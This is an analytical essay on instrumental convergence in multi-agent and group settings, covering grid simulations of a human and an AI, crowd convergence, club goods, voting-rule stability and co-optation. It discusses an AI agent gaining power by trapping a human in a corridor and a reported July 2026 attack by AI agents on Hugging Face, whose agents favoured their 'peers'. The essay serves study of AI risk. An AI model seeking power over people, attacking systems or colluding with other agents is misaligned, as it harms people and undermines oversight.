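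### A human and an AI on a small grid

The theorem does not cover players with unrelated goals. Harris and Suo (2022) studied this case in *Instrumental convergence* and two companion posts by computing POWER for two simulated agents on a grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI.

The simplest map is a three-by-three grid. On each turn, each agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put. The agents can pass through each other and share a cell. Since each agent can be in any of nine cells, there are 81 joint states. Each agent has a separate reward for every joint state, drawn at random between 0 and 1.

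Harris and Suo find the agents' plans one after the other:

1. They draw a reward function for each agent.
2. They work out the human's best plan on a grid where the AI moves at random. This stands for a person who has adapted to a world without powerful AI.
3. They fix the human's plan and work out the AI's best plan against it. This reflects the assumption that an AI would learn so much faster than people that they would seem to stand still.
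4. They repeat this for many pairs of reward functions, and calculate how much reward each agent can expect, on average, from each joint state. These averages are the agents' POWERs.

They vary how similar the agents' final goals are by changing how they draw the rewards. At a correlation of 1, both agents get the same reward function, and at 0, their reward functions are independent. At a value in between, such as 0.3, the agents share a reward function in 30% of draws and have independent ones in the other 70%.

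Harris and Suo measure whether the agents' instrumental goals agree by correlating the two agents' POWERs across the joint states. A positive correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be good for the other, while a negative one means they tend to be bad for the other.

When the human and the AI had identical final goals, the correlation between their POWERs was also 1. The human had slightly more POWER when the AI was in the centre and the human was in a corner (0.9206) than when their positions were reversed (0.9139). The centre offers the most options, and the AI was better at using them for their common goal.

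When the final goals were independent, the agents' POWERs were negatively correlated (about −0.5), which Harris and Suo call "instrumental misalignment-by-default". The human now had the most POWER at the centre with the AI stuck in a corner, and the least when the AI had the most options. The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was. On this grid, the correlation between POWERs rose to zero only when the correlation between final goals reached about 0.2.

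### A maze where the agents can block each other

Harris and Suo then moved the agents to a maze with 31 open cells, keeping their final goals independent. They compared agents that optimized almost entirely for their next few moves (γ = 0.1) with agents that planned far ahead (γ = 0.99). In some runs, they barred the two agents from occupying the same cell, so one could block the other.

| | Agents can overlap | Agents cannot overlap |
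|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Each figure is the correlation between the two agents' POWERs. All four are negative, but the rule against overlapping had opposite effects on the two kinds of agent.

The rule made the conflict milder for short-sighted agents. Each agent now lost a possible move when the two stood next to each other, so both did better by keeping apart. In one position, where the AI stood beside the human in a corridor, the rule reduced the human's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640. In another, where the AI was further away at a junction, the human's POWER fell only from 0.653 to 0.651.

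For far-sighted agents, the rule made the conflict worse because of a dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze. The AI could trap the human inside by standing at the entrance. The AI's POWER was highest in positions where it could do this, and the human's POWER was low there. Harris and Suo noticed that the effect appeared quite abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9.

Being able to trap the human was valuable to the AI, but it may not have usually done so, because blocking the corridor would require it to stay at the entrance and give up its own freedom to move. In a comment on the first post, Harris says that the AI in this maze would rather keep its own options open than restrict the human's, although it values having the choice.

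### How much of the conflict comes from the set-up

In the same post, Harris describes the results as direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis. They support the usefulness claim, because some positions were valuable to both agents across a wide range of goals. It is less clear whether they show that agents with unrelated goals generally compete.

The results depend heavily on what the agents care about. In these experiments, each agent's reward depends on where both agents are. Whenever the AI moves, the rewards available to the human change, even if the two never touch. Each agent therefore wants to influence the other's position.

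Suppose instead that each agent cared only about which cell it was in. If the agents could also occupy the same cell, neither would affect the other, and each agent's POWER would depend only on its own position. The correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's across all joint states would then be zero. Independent goals led to conflict on the small grid because each agent's goal was partly about the other agent. Many real goals are like this, but many aren't, such as those of two people who want to read different books in different rooms.

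The rule against overlapping adds physical obstruction as a source of conflict, since two agents can't use the same corridor at once. When Harris and Suo introduced the rule, the far-sighted agents' correlation fell from −0.32 to −0.45, which suggests that obstruction can make conflict worse. But the rewards still depended on both agents' positions, so these runs don't show how much conflict obstruction would cause alone.

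The human is also at an unusual disadvantage, because it keeps following a plan it made for a world where the AI moved at random. Stavrianos's definition measures how well a player could do by responding to the others, while the experiment measures how well the human does with an outdated plan as the AI exploits that plan. Harris and Suo chose this design to represent a world that an AI dominates. A human who could adapt might do better, and its conflict with the AI might be weaker. The design is therefore a poor model of a group whose members learn at similar speeds.

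Harris and Suo describe their conclusions as based on anecdotal examples, and they report only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They also note that real rewards are much sparser than their random ones. They released their code so that others could look for settings where the conflict doesn't occur.

### From optimal play to trained systems

All these results are about agents that carry out the best possible plan for a known reward function. Modern AI systems are different, and Turner came to think the difference was serious. In May 2023, he added a note to his earlier post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment".

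His reason is that a trained system need not want reward or anything the reward function describes. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a reward, which a training algorithm uses to make the system more or less likely to do the same again. Counting the reward functions that favour staying switched on therefore doesn't show how many trained systems would try to stay on. Turner put a similar warning at the top of his own copy of Stavrianos's post, that treating reward functions as goals can seriously damage one's understanding of how AI works.

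Thorstad cites two later attempts to narrow this gap with theorems that build on the same framework. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extend the argument beyond optimal agents, and Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argue that incentives to seek power can persist in trained agents under some simplifying assumptions. Thorstad expects many of his objections to apply to these theorems too.

The theorems remain true despite Turner's warning, and some uses of them are unaffected. The agents on the grid follow the best plan for their rewards because Harris and Suo computed that plan. If we already know what a person or a firm wants, we can treat the rewards as a description of those wants, and how they came about doesn't matter. The theorems are least useful for predicting a trained system whose goals we don't know.

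### Treating a group as a player

None of this work models a group as an agent. Stavrianos's players are separate, and they are rivals in the constant-sum games his theorem covers. The agents on the grid are more like neighbours. The team project in Stavrianos's post is about how much one member can achieve given what her teammates do, not what the team could achieve together.

A committee could count as a single player if its votes reliably led to action. Its POWER would then be an average over the goals it might have. A reader of Harris's post asked why we should average over goals, since a machine built only to make paperclips could be very good at that and useless for anything else. Many organisations are similarly specialised. A lifeboat service has boats, crews and rules that suit one purpose, so its POWER could be low even if it is very good at rescuing people. Harris replied that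 a capable paperclip-maker would probably first gather means that serve many goals, and then use them up on its own goal. That seems plausible for an organisation that is still growing, but less so for one that has already bought specialised equipment.

Treating the committee as one player also leaves out what happens between its members. Suppose three members choose between two projects by majority vote. Each member is equally likely to prefer either project, independently of the others. She votes for her favourite and gets 1 if it wins and 0 otherwise. Her favourite loses only if both other members vote against it, which happens a quarter of the time, so each member has a POWER of 0.75.

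If one member replaces a colleague with an ally who always votes as she does, the two of them win every vote and her POWER rises to 1. The remaining member can no longer affect the result and gets what she wants only half the time, so her POWER falls to 0.5. The definition gives the right figures before and after the replacement, but it can't represent the replacement as the first member's choice, because it takes the other voters' strategies as given. Representing that choice would require a game with an earlier round in which members decide who gets to vote. Stavrianos planned to extend POWER to games with several rounds, which could include such a round.

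## Shared sub-goals among agents with different goals

A coalition has no goal of its own, so the original argument gives no reason to expect it to seek anything. But its members may all need some of the same means, such as resources or influence, to reach their different goals. If those means are all the members can agree to pursue together, the coalition could end up seeking them anyway.

*The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds*, a short forum post, considers agents whose goals differ but don't conflict. It predicts that as a crowd of such agents gets larger and more diverse, they will increasingly collaborate on means that serve almost any goal.

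### Four settlers in a valley

Two agents have a good reason to collaborate if some action would help both of them and would be harder or impossible for either alone. A larger group can do things that a smaller one can't, so adding agents expands the list of possible projects. But a project is useful to everyone only if it is also useful to each newcomer, so the list of projects that are useful to everyone can only shrink or stay the same. The projects most likely to stay on that list are the instrumentally convergent ones, because they help with the widest variety of goals.

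Suppose four people settle in a valley, one after another. The table lists seven projects they might take on, how many people each needs, and who would find it useful.

| Project | People needed | Vegetable grower | Orchard-keeper | Potter | Astronomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kiln | 1 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Deer fence | 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Water pipe | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
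| Road to market | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Telephone mast | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power line | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The common set is the intersection of the settlers' individual lists, meaning the projects that appear on every one of them. It changes like this as they arrive:

| Latest arrival | Useful to every settler so far | Of these, the ones they have enough people for |
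|---|---|---|
| Vegetable grower | Greenhouse, fence, pipe, road, mast, power line | Greenhouse |
| Orchard-keeper | Fence, pipe, road, mast, power line | Fence, pipe |
| Potter | Pipe, road, mast, power line | Pipe, road, mast |
| Astronomer | Mast, power line | Mast, power line |

As more settlers join, the number of common projects falls from six to two, while the number of projects they have enough people for rises from two to all seven. The greenhouse and the fence drop out early because they suit particular crops. Electricity and telephones help with nearly anything, so they remain. The last column shows that a newcomer can also reduce the number of common projects the group has enough people for, from three with three settlers to two with four.

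### Useful to most, or useful to all

The original argument is about sub-goals that help with most goals, but a whole group shares a sub-goal only if it helps with every member's goal. The LessWrong Wiki's page on instrumental convergence suggests, as a rough standard, that a type of strategy is convergent if the best plans for at least 90% of goals include it. Suppose a sub-goal is useful for exactly 90% of goals, and each agent's goal is independent of the others'. The chance that it is useful to all of ten agents is 0.9^10, or about 35%. For a hundred agents, it is about 1 in 38,000.

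A sub-goal that helps with only half of all goals has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being useful to all of ten agents. The set of sub-goals shared by every agent therefore quickly comes to favour general means as the group grows, but in a large crowd with independent goals it will probably be empty. The 90% figure may also be too high, since Gallow found no bias towards survival or resources as such among randomly chosen desires.

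The post anticipates this problem and predicts that, even if no sub-goal suits everyone, large coalitions will form around ambitious, general ones. This depends on collaboration bringing nonlinear returns, meaning that a group achieves more than the sum of what its members could achieve alone. In the crowd of a hundred, about 90 agents would want the more general sub-goal and about 50 would want the narrower one. The claim about coalitions is easier to defend because a single dissenter doesn't refute it. An agent that wants to keep electricity use low would remove the power line from the set of sub-goals common to all, but the others could still build it.

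### Why a smaller group might do better

A general project can attract more people, but this matters only if the extra people make it more valuable to each participant. Suppose the settlers have time for one project this year. The road would be worth 8 each to the grower, the orchard-keeper and the potter, while the power line would be worth 5 each to those three and the astronomer. The three should build the road and leave the astronomer out. If the power line were worth 10 to each, they should build it with her instead. The crowd argument holds only if the returns to scale outweigh the advantage of a narrower project that suits fewer people better.

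A crowd also has to choose a specific plan. According to the wiki page, "acquire resources" is a plausible convergent strategy because it is so general, while mining resources with pickaxes is much less likely to be the best plan. Even a useful project may not be worth pursuing. The astronomer benefits from a power line, but she may do better with her own solar panel. Agents who all want energy may therefore have no energy project in common.

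Agents who share no sub-goal can still cooperate by trading. The astronomer could help with the road in return for help with her observatory. The crowd argument leaves out trade, which is a serious gap because people with different needs often have the most to offer each other. But trades become harder to arrange as a group grows. Four settlers make 6 pairs who might need to reach a deal, and a hundred make 4,950. Money reduces this difficulty because almost everyone will accept it, which makes it a good example of a general means. The crowd argument is therefore most useful where agents can talk to one another but have no easy way to pay one another.

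The post's author expects the same pattern in a market, where goods that are useful to everyone should have high prices. That is true only if the goods are scarce. Air, for example, is useful to everyone but free. People who want a scarce good have a reason to compete for it.

### Communication and shareable resources

In the original argument, convergence is stronger when an agent has a more ambitious or distant goal and is better at choosing how to reach it. The author expects convergence in a crowd to increase with the number and diversity of its agents, and suggests that a crowd may want slightly different things than a single agent would.

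One sub-goal is to communicate and organise better. The settlers have to agree on where the road goes and who digs on which day, whereas the chess robot can play without consulting anyone. A telephone mast would make nearly every later project easier, so the settlers have reason to want one even before they know what those projects will be.

The other prediction is that a crowd will prefer resources that all its members can use in full over those they have to divide. Administrator credentials for a shared computer system, which let whoever holds them change almost anything on it, are an example of the first kind, and money is an example of the second. Four agents who find $100 get $25 each if they split it evenly, but all four can use the same password.

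The author considers whether these sub-goals are new. Serving many diverse goals could be much like serving one long-term goal, and better communication could help a group as better thinking helps an individual. On that view, the settlers' mast is a form of self-improvement. The author thinks a good enough theory of agents composed of other agents might reduce the crowd's case to the original single-agent case.

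### The economics of clubs

Economists have studied shareable resources as club goods. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owners can keep people from using it. A sandwich is both rival and excludable. A club good is excludable but not rival, at least until too many people use it. The password fits this description because its holders can use it at the same time and can refuse to tell anyone else.

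In *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), James Buchanan asked how large a club should be. Adding members reduces each member's share of the cost but increases crowding. For example, a swimming pool might cost $1,200 a year, while crowding costs each member the equivalent of $3 for every person in the club.

| Members | Share of the cost | Cost of crowding | Total per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $120 | $30 | $150 |
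| 20 | $60 | $60 | $120 |
| 40 | $30 | $120 | $150 |

The club's members gain from each person they admit until there are 20 members, and lose from each one after that. If the pool never became crowded, they would have no reason to stop admitting people who paid their share. If a group instead has a fixed sum of money to divide, its members lose by admitting anyone who brings in less than an average share.

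The author's prediction therefore implies that a coalition built around something its members can share freely can be large and open, whereas one built around money has reason to be selective. Free riding is also easier to limit when a coalition can exclude people from what it builds. The settlers could refuse to connect anyone who didn't help build the power line, but would find it harder to keep a shirker off an open road.

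A password is an imperfect club good, because one holder can change it and lock the others out, or use it to delete their work. If it has to stay secret, it is also subject to crowding, since each additional holder makes a leak more likely. A group that depends on a secret therefore has a reason to stay small. If each holder has an independent 1% chance of giving the password away in a given month, the chance that somebody does is about 10% with ten holders and about 63% with a hundred.

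### When everyone wants the same thing for themselves

The author assumes that the agents' goals don't conflict, and expects things to get much more complicated if they do. This assumption is hard to satisfy, because two agents can have compatible final goals, such as proving a theorem and designing a bridge, and still both need the only fast computer. The more general a means is, the more agents will want it, so convergence can cause conflict between agents who would otherwise have no reason for it. In Harris and Suo's grid experiments, agents with independent goals tended to want positions that were bad for each other.

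A commenter on the post gives the example of *Highlander*, in which immortals fight until only one survives and wins the power to rule mankind. The commenter suggests that people may cooperate only because none of them can accomplish much alone. If so, the nonlinear returns the author relies on could disappear once one agent became powerful enough to do without the others.

The commenter also argues that "I alone shall rule!" is itself a convergent goal, but one that refers to whoever holds it. All the immortals might say it, but each would mean a different outcome. The sub-goals that Bostrom lists also refer to whoever holds them. An agent has reason to preserve its own final goal, but it has reason to protect another agent only if it finds that agent useful or cares about it for its own sake. Agents can therefore all have the same sub-goal without having anything to work on together.

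If a resource is scarce and can't be shared, the fact that everyone wants it is as much a reason to expect a fight as to expect cooperation. Shareability is therefore more important than the author suggests in describing it as something that might make a resource more appealing to a crowd.

### Between trivial and false

The author thinks one version of the idea is trivial and another is empirically false, with a useful concept somewhere in between. The trivial version is presumably that agents who cooperate only on what helps all of them will choose things that help with many different goals. This almost follows from the definition of instrumental convergence. A clearly false version is that every large, diverse crowd will band together to seek power. Pedestrians on a busy street, for example, have very diverse goals and mostly try not to bump into each other.

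An intermediate claim is that means useful for many goals may attract the largest coalitions when members gain from working together, can easily share the gains, and can easily reach agreement and keep free riders out. Researchers could test this by giving groups of different sizes the same choice of projects and checking whether the larger and more varied groups chose projects that serve more goals.

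Nothing establishes that the post came before OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, so the post cannot be credited with predicting the attack. The agents' behaviour also fits the crowd argument only partly. According to that argument, agents will help with projects that serve their own goals, but Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, quotes an observer who found that these agents often wanted to help their "peers" even when this did nothing for their own tasks.

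### Could the members stop it?

Another comment on the post counters that if agents understand this dynamic and don't want their collective to drift towards convergent sub-goals, they have a reason to coordinate to prevent it. The commenter recalls Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, arguing for something similar.

The commenter considers this effect more fragile than the original one because agents who benefit from the drift have a reason to break up the opposition. The opponents would also face the free-rider problem. They would need to communicate, organise and monitor the others, so they would have to pursue some of the same sub-goals.

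How hard it is to block a project depends on how many of the available people it needs. The power line takes all four settlers, so the potter can stop it on her own by staying at home. If forty people lived in the valley and any four could build it, thirty-seven would have to refuse to stop it. A larger crowd makes general projects easier to carry out and harder for a few members to block.

The commenter adds, more hopefully, that people have some control over how they create AI agents and collectives, and could make this kind of resistance easier. For example, the designers of a shared computer system could require several agents to approve any use of administrator access. A few dissenters could then block its use, as the potter can block the power line.

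## Committees that can change their own rules

A group that can amend its own rules is in much the same position as the chess robot when someone offers to change its goal to playing checkers. The group can keep the procedure that produces its present goal, or change the procedure and perhaps end up with a different goal.

For the robot, the standard argument favours refusing, because it would play less chess after the change.

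### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent may drop its goal. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The argument for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality.

Suppose the chess robot changes its goal from chess to checkers on Monday night and passes up a game of chess on Tuesday. It doesn't pass up any games while winning at chess is its goal, so it never fails to take a means required by a goal it has at the time.

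The natural reply is that the robot makes its mistake on Monday night. In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic simplifies one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a button. Keeping the goal is a necessary means to painting the wall. The critic concludes that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal then.

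Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection. They treat keeping a goal as an exception to the rule that it is irrational to give up a necessary means to that goal. Marian would be irrational to throw away her only brush, but not to give up her goal of painting the wall, because by the time the wall goes unpainted she no longer wants it painted. The critic replies that an agent is irrational if it fails to take the necessary means, no matter when the resulting failure occurs.

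The critic seems right about any agent that judges the future by its present goal. Suppose the robot has two days left, Monday and Tuesday. It can win five games of chess each day, or it can change its goal after Monday and win eight games of checkers on Tuesday. Judged by Monday's goal, only chess wins count, so keeping the goal gives ten wins and changing it gives five. But if the robot judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, changing gives thirteen wins and keeping gives ten. Another commenter notes that an agent that judged this way would want to switch immediately to whatever goal was easiest to achieve.

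Southan replies that the paper assumes neither way of judging and does not predict what agents will do. He accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that an AI might preserve its goals for other reasons. The timing problem therefore challenges only the step from "keeping the goal would help" to "a rational agent must keep it", not the claim that keeping it helps.

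The problem is less serious for groups. If a chess club votes to become a checkers club, the club's goal changes, but some of its members still want to play chess. They can foresee that they will be unhappy with the change, so they have an ordinary reason to vote against it. Whether the club keeps its goal then depends on how many votes they have.

### Changing a goal to win trust

An agent may also have a good reason to change its goal. As an exception, Bostrom described an agent that adopts a new final goal of honouring its commitments so that others will make agreements with it. A robot that cares only about chess would promise to return a borrowed computer and then keep it, because the computer helps it win. An owner who knew this would refuse to lend the computer. A robot that also valued keeping promises for its own sake could borrow the computer, and might win more games as a result.

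The owner has to be able to tell that the change is real, which is difficult if it happens inside a mind or a program. A committee can make a similar change by adopting a written rule that anyone can read.

Suppose a five-member committee runs a village hall. It could borrow $10,000 for solar panels that would save the hall $13,000, then repay $11,000 and come out $2,000 ahead. But once it had the panels, it could keep another $11,000 by refusing to repay. If three votes are enough to refuse, and the lender has no other way to recover her money, she may decide not to lend.

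The committee could require all five votes to refuse repayment. If the treasurer always votes to pay debts, this rule protects the lender unless three members can repeal it. So the lender needs to know how many votes it takes to change the rules, as well as how the treasurer votes.

### Voting on the voting rule

In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), the economists Barbera and Jackson ask which voting rules would survive a vote on whether to replace them. In their model, a rule is the number of votes, s, that a proposal needs to defeat the status quo. A rule is self-stable if no alternative threshold has the support of at least s members, the number needed to replace the rule.

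Members vote on the threshold before they know which proposals will come up. Each member has some probability p of favouring a future change, independently of the others, and gets 1 if the vote goes her way and 0 if it doesn't. Her expected payoff from a threshold is therefore her chance of getting her way:

U(s) = p × [chance that at least s − 1 others favour the change] + (1 − p) × [chance that at most s − 1 others favour it]

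The timing of the vote on the threshold matters. If members already know whether they support a proposal, and the same threshold applies to rule changes, a vote on the threshold can't alter the result. Supporters of a failing proposal would like a lower threshold, but they have too few votes to lower it.

Barbera and Jackson give an example with five members. Members 1, 2 and 3 each have a 1/2 chance of favouring change, member 4 has a 3/8 chance, and member 5 has a 3/16 chance. Putting these figures into the formula gives each member's chance of getting her way:

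| Votes needed for a change | Members 1, 2 and 3 (each) | Member 4 | Member 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.3% | 43.8% | 25.1% |
| 2 | 68.0% | 60.5% | 46.5% |
| 3 | 67.8% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| 4 | 57.0% | 68.4% | 82.4% |
| 5 | 50.9% | 63.4% | 82.1% |

The first three members like a threshold of 2 best, member 4 prefers 3, and member 5 prefers 4. When exactly two of the five favour a change, each of the first three members has a 50.3% chance of being one of the two, so she slightly prefers that two votes be enough. Members 4 and 5 have chances of about 34% and 15%, so they would rather the change failed.

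Now suppose the committee uses its current threshold to vote on replacing that threshold:

| Current threshold | Proposed threshold | Members in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | All five | Passes |
| 2 | 3 | 4 and 5 | Passes |
| 3 | 2 | 1, 2 and 3 | Passes |
| 4 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Passes |
| 5 | 4 | All five | Passes |

No threshold is self-stable. Three members can lower the threshold from 3 to 2, but two votes are then enough to raise it again.

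### When a stable rule exists

If all members are equally likely to favour change and their number is odd, majority rule is the only self-stable rule. This is true even if each member has only a 1% chance of favouring change, because however a vote splits, each member is more likely to be on the larger side and so wants that side to win.

Barbera and Jackson prove that a self-stable rule also exists if the members fall into two types, or if their median preferred threshold is at least a majority. With three or more types there may be none, as in the committee of five. But if a committee has no self-stable rule, the opposite committee, in which each member's chance of favouring change is 1 − p instead of p, has one. So fewer than half of possible committees lack a self-stable rule.

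A self-stable rule need not be majority rule. In another of their examples, four cautious members each have a 1% chance of favouring change and six eager members each have a 99% chance. The cautious members prefer a threshold of 8 votes, and the eager members prefer 4. Majority rule requires six votes, so the eager members can lower the threshold to 4. The four cautious members then have enough votes to raise it to 8, and the six eager members can't lower it again. The self-stable thresholds are 7 and 8.

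The eager members end up worse off than under majority rule, so they should keep that rule if they can see two votes ahead. The self-stability test covers only the next vote, so a rule that fails it may still last if its opponents expect a change to backfire or have little to gain. In the committee of five, for example, lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 improves the first three members' chances by only 0.2 percentage points.

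### A higher threshold for changing the rules

In Barbera and Jackson's model, a constitution has one voting threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing that threshold. They find that majority rule is never replaced if changing it requires unanimity, because at least one member would object to raising the threshold and at least one to lowering it.

A less strict requirement can be enough. If the committee of five takes ordinary decisions by three votes but needs four to change that rule, the first three members can no longer lower the threshold. But the same requirement would also protect a worse rule. A threshold of two would be just as secure, because only members 4 and 5 want to raise it, yet members would get their way 62% of the time on average, compared with 69% under majority rule.

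A two-thirds requirement for changing the rules doesn't always protect majority rule. In a committee of 16 with eleven eager members and five cautious ones, the eleven would vote to lower the threshold below a majority, and they make up just over two-thirds of the committee.

Making the rules easier to change than ordinary policy is likely to cause instability. Until 2000, California required two-thirds of voters to approve school bonds, but a ballot proposition could change that requirement with a simple majority. Proposition 39 lowered the requirement to 55%. It passed with 53.4% of the vote, too little to approve a school bond under either the old rule or the new one.

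These results assume that a member cares only about how often she gets her way, and that she values winning a change as much as blocking one she opposes. If members differ in how much they value each, even a committee with two types of member can lack a self-stable rule.

### When every member has a veto

Unanimity protects members from changes they dislike, but it also makes the group pass up opportunities. John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, once saw nothing wrong with this. His example was an agent that won't swap an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one, or vice versa. Its preferences are incomplete, because it neither ranks one pizza above the other nor regards them as equally good. It behaves like a committee of two people with opposite tastes, each of whom can veto any swap. Unlike the driver whose preferences run in a circle, it can't be drawn into repeating the same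 trades until it runs out of money.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell withdraw this defence. They argue that incomplete preferences lead to a dominated strategy, meaning a plan that is worse than another available plan by the agent's own standards. The committee's members can do better by agreeing a contract before they know which choices they will face.

Suppose a baker and a bookseller share a shop, and each can veto any change to it. Next month their landlord will offer them either a kitchen or a reading room. The baker would gain 10 from the kitchen, but the bookseller would lose 2 because of the lost shelf space. The bookseller would gain 10 from the reading room, but the baker would lose 2. The partner who would lose 2 will veto either offer.

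If the offers are equally likely, a contract to accept whichever one comes is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4 to each partner. Both should sign it, even if they are entirely selfish.

The same contract may not suit them if one offer is more likely. The table compares three policies, including one of always accepting the reading room but tossing a coin to decide whether to accept the kitchen. Each cell gives the baker's expected gain, then the bookseller's.

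| Policy | Offers equally likely | Kitchen 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Accept either offer | 4, 4 | 8.8, −0.8 |
| Accept the reading room, toss a coin for the kitchen | 1.5, 4.5 | 4.3, 0.1 |

If the kitchen is 90% likely, the bookseller would reject every offer, but the coin toss makes both partners better off than their vetoes do.

Once the partners sign a contract, the shop acts more like a single agent. A shop that accepts either offer behaves as if it valued the two partners' gains equally. The coin toss fits an agent that values the bookseller's gains five times as much as the other partner's, because the kitchen is then worth 10 − 5 × 2 = 0 and the agent is indifferent to getting one. The shop's new goal therefore depends partly on which offers seemed likely when the partners signed.

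### Obstacles to the contract

If the landlord offers the kitchen, the bookseller will want her veto back, and the contract is useful only if she can't just take the veto back. The village hall had the same difficulty with its lender. A veto over amendments helps because the baker can refuse to release her from the contract, but somebody still has to make her comply.

The partners may also hide what they stand to gain or lose. The bookseller could claim that she would lose 9 from the kitchen instead of 2, hoping for better terms, and the baker might then decide that a deal isn't worthwhile. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this problem can be unavoidable. When a buyer and a seller each privately know what a good is worth to them, and it is uncertain who values it more, no voluntary arrangement can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

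The partners should also keep their vetoes if drawing up the contract would reduce each one's payoff by more than 4, even when the offers are equally likely. A group that faces many small, unpredictable choices may therefore never replace its vetoes with a complete joint policy.

Another objection is that the shop can avoid the loss without forming complete preferences. The partners could choose a plan for next month and stick to it while still disagreeing about whether a kitchen is better than a reading room. That would secure the gain of 4 each. The contract argument therefore supports making binding plans more strongly than it supports the prediction that every group will come to have one fixed goal.

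The dispute matters for a proposal to train AI agents with incomplete preferences, so that they would neither resist being switched off nor try to cause it. If *Why Not Subagents?* is right, such an agent might have reason to fill in the missing preferences, though that reason is weaker if sticking to a plan is enough.

### Who gains from a new rule

A rule change that serves the whole group's goal in one committee can serve only some of the members in another. Suppose five people vote on whether to launch a lifeboat when a distress report comes in. They all want to launch if someone is in danger and stay ashore otherwise, and each independently judges a report correctly 70% of the time.

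| Votes needed to launch | Real emergencies missed | False alarms that lead to a launch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 3% | 47% |

If real emergencies and false alarms are equally common, the lower threshold is better as long as missing an emergency is more than about 2.3 times as bad as launching on a false alarm. The crew would surely consider it at least that bad, so all five should vote for the change.

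In Barbera and Jackson's committee of five, three members gain 0.2 percentage points each from the same move from 3 to 2, while member 4 loses about 11 points and member 5 loses about 25. The move passes because the three who gain have the deciding votes.

Everyone expects to gain from the shop's contract, as with the lifeboat vote. The village hall's repayment rule also serves the committee's goal, because the hall can't get its panels without the lender's trust. Repealing the rule after the panels arrive would leave the hall with more money this time, but could prevent it from getting another loan.

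Requiring unanimity for rule changes would stop the three members from making a small gain at the expense of the other two. But it would let one lifeboat volunteer who dislikes being woken at night block a change that would save lives. A high threshold protects the group's goal only if the current rules already serve it well.

All this assumes that the set of voters stays the same. Members who are one vote short of changing the rules could also try to admit a new voter who agrees with them.

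## Organisations that choose their own members

New members bring both their work and their votes, and the existing members may want only one of these. A theatre company that turns down an actor because he never learns his lines is protecting its plays, but if it turns down a good actor because he would vote to replace the director, it may be protecting only the director.

Even if groups shape their own membership, as the thesis about membership and incentives predicts, this may serve the group's goal or just the people already in charge. A useful test is whether those people would still refuse a newcomer if she could join without voting rights.

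In co-optation, an organisation's existing members choose its new ones. Company boards, academic departments and private clubs often recruit this way. The sociologist Philip Selznick used the word in another sense, to mean an organisation's practice of absorbing outsiders to stop them from threatening it.

### Talented or like-minded

Moisson and Tirole (2026), in *Meritocracy and Homophily in Collegial Organizations*, model an organisation with an even number of members, each of whom belongs to group A or group B. The groups might differ in politics, gender, field of research or circle of friends. Each period has three steps:

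1. One member leaves at random.
2. One candidate from each group applies. Each candidate is either talented or mediocre, and everyone can see which.
3. The remaining members choose one of the two candidates by majority vote.

A member gains s from a talented colleague of either group, and b from a colleague of her own group, talented or not. Both are total gains over the time the two expect to serve together. Moisson and Tirole assume that s is larger than b, because otherwise the majority would always choose its own candidate.

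When the candidates are equally talented, members of the majority can choose people like themselves without giving up talent. Control of the vote is therefore valuable, and members consider later votes when they decide whom to admit.

Suppose the minority's candidate is talented and the majority's is mediocre. Leaving later votes aside, everyone does better with the talented candidate. A majority with votes to spare admits her, because it will still be in control at the next vote whoever leaves. But if a bare majority admits her, the two groups become equal in size, and the old minority takes control if the next person to leave comes from the old majority.

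Moisson and Tirole prove that only two patterns of behaviour are possible if the groups have the same tastes and each responds as well as it can to the other. In a meritocracy, the majority always admits the more talented candidate. In "basic entrenchment", a bare majority prefers its own mediocre candidate to a talented outsider, while larger majorities still choose by talent.

### One vote on a board of four

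Suppose a four-member board has just lost a member, leaving two As and one B to vote. The A candidate is mediocre and the B candidate is talented. A like-minded colleague is worth 10. At any later vote, there is a 20% chance that the A candidate is more talented, a 20% chance that the B candidate is, and a 60% chance that they are equally talented.

Members value a benefit one period away at 96% of what it would be worth today, and each has a one-in-four chance of leaving before the next vote. A benefit at the next vote is therefore worth 0.96 × 0.75 = 0.72 of the same benefit today. The table shows the choice for an A who will still be on the board at the next vote.

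| The As admit | Value to each A now | Who votes next time |
|---|---|---|
| The mediocre A | 10 | Two As and one B (2/3 chance), or three As (1/3) |
| The talented B | s | Two As and one B (2/3 chance), or one A and two Bs (1/3) |

The future differs only in the one-in-three case, where an A has either two allies or none. Suppose both groups choose by talent and favour their own candidate in a tie. The As then get a like-minded colleague 80% of the time if they are in control, and 20% of the time if the Bs are. The difference is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 at the next vote.

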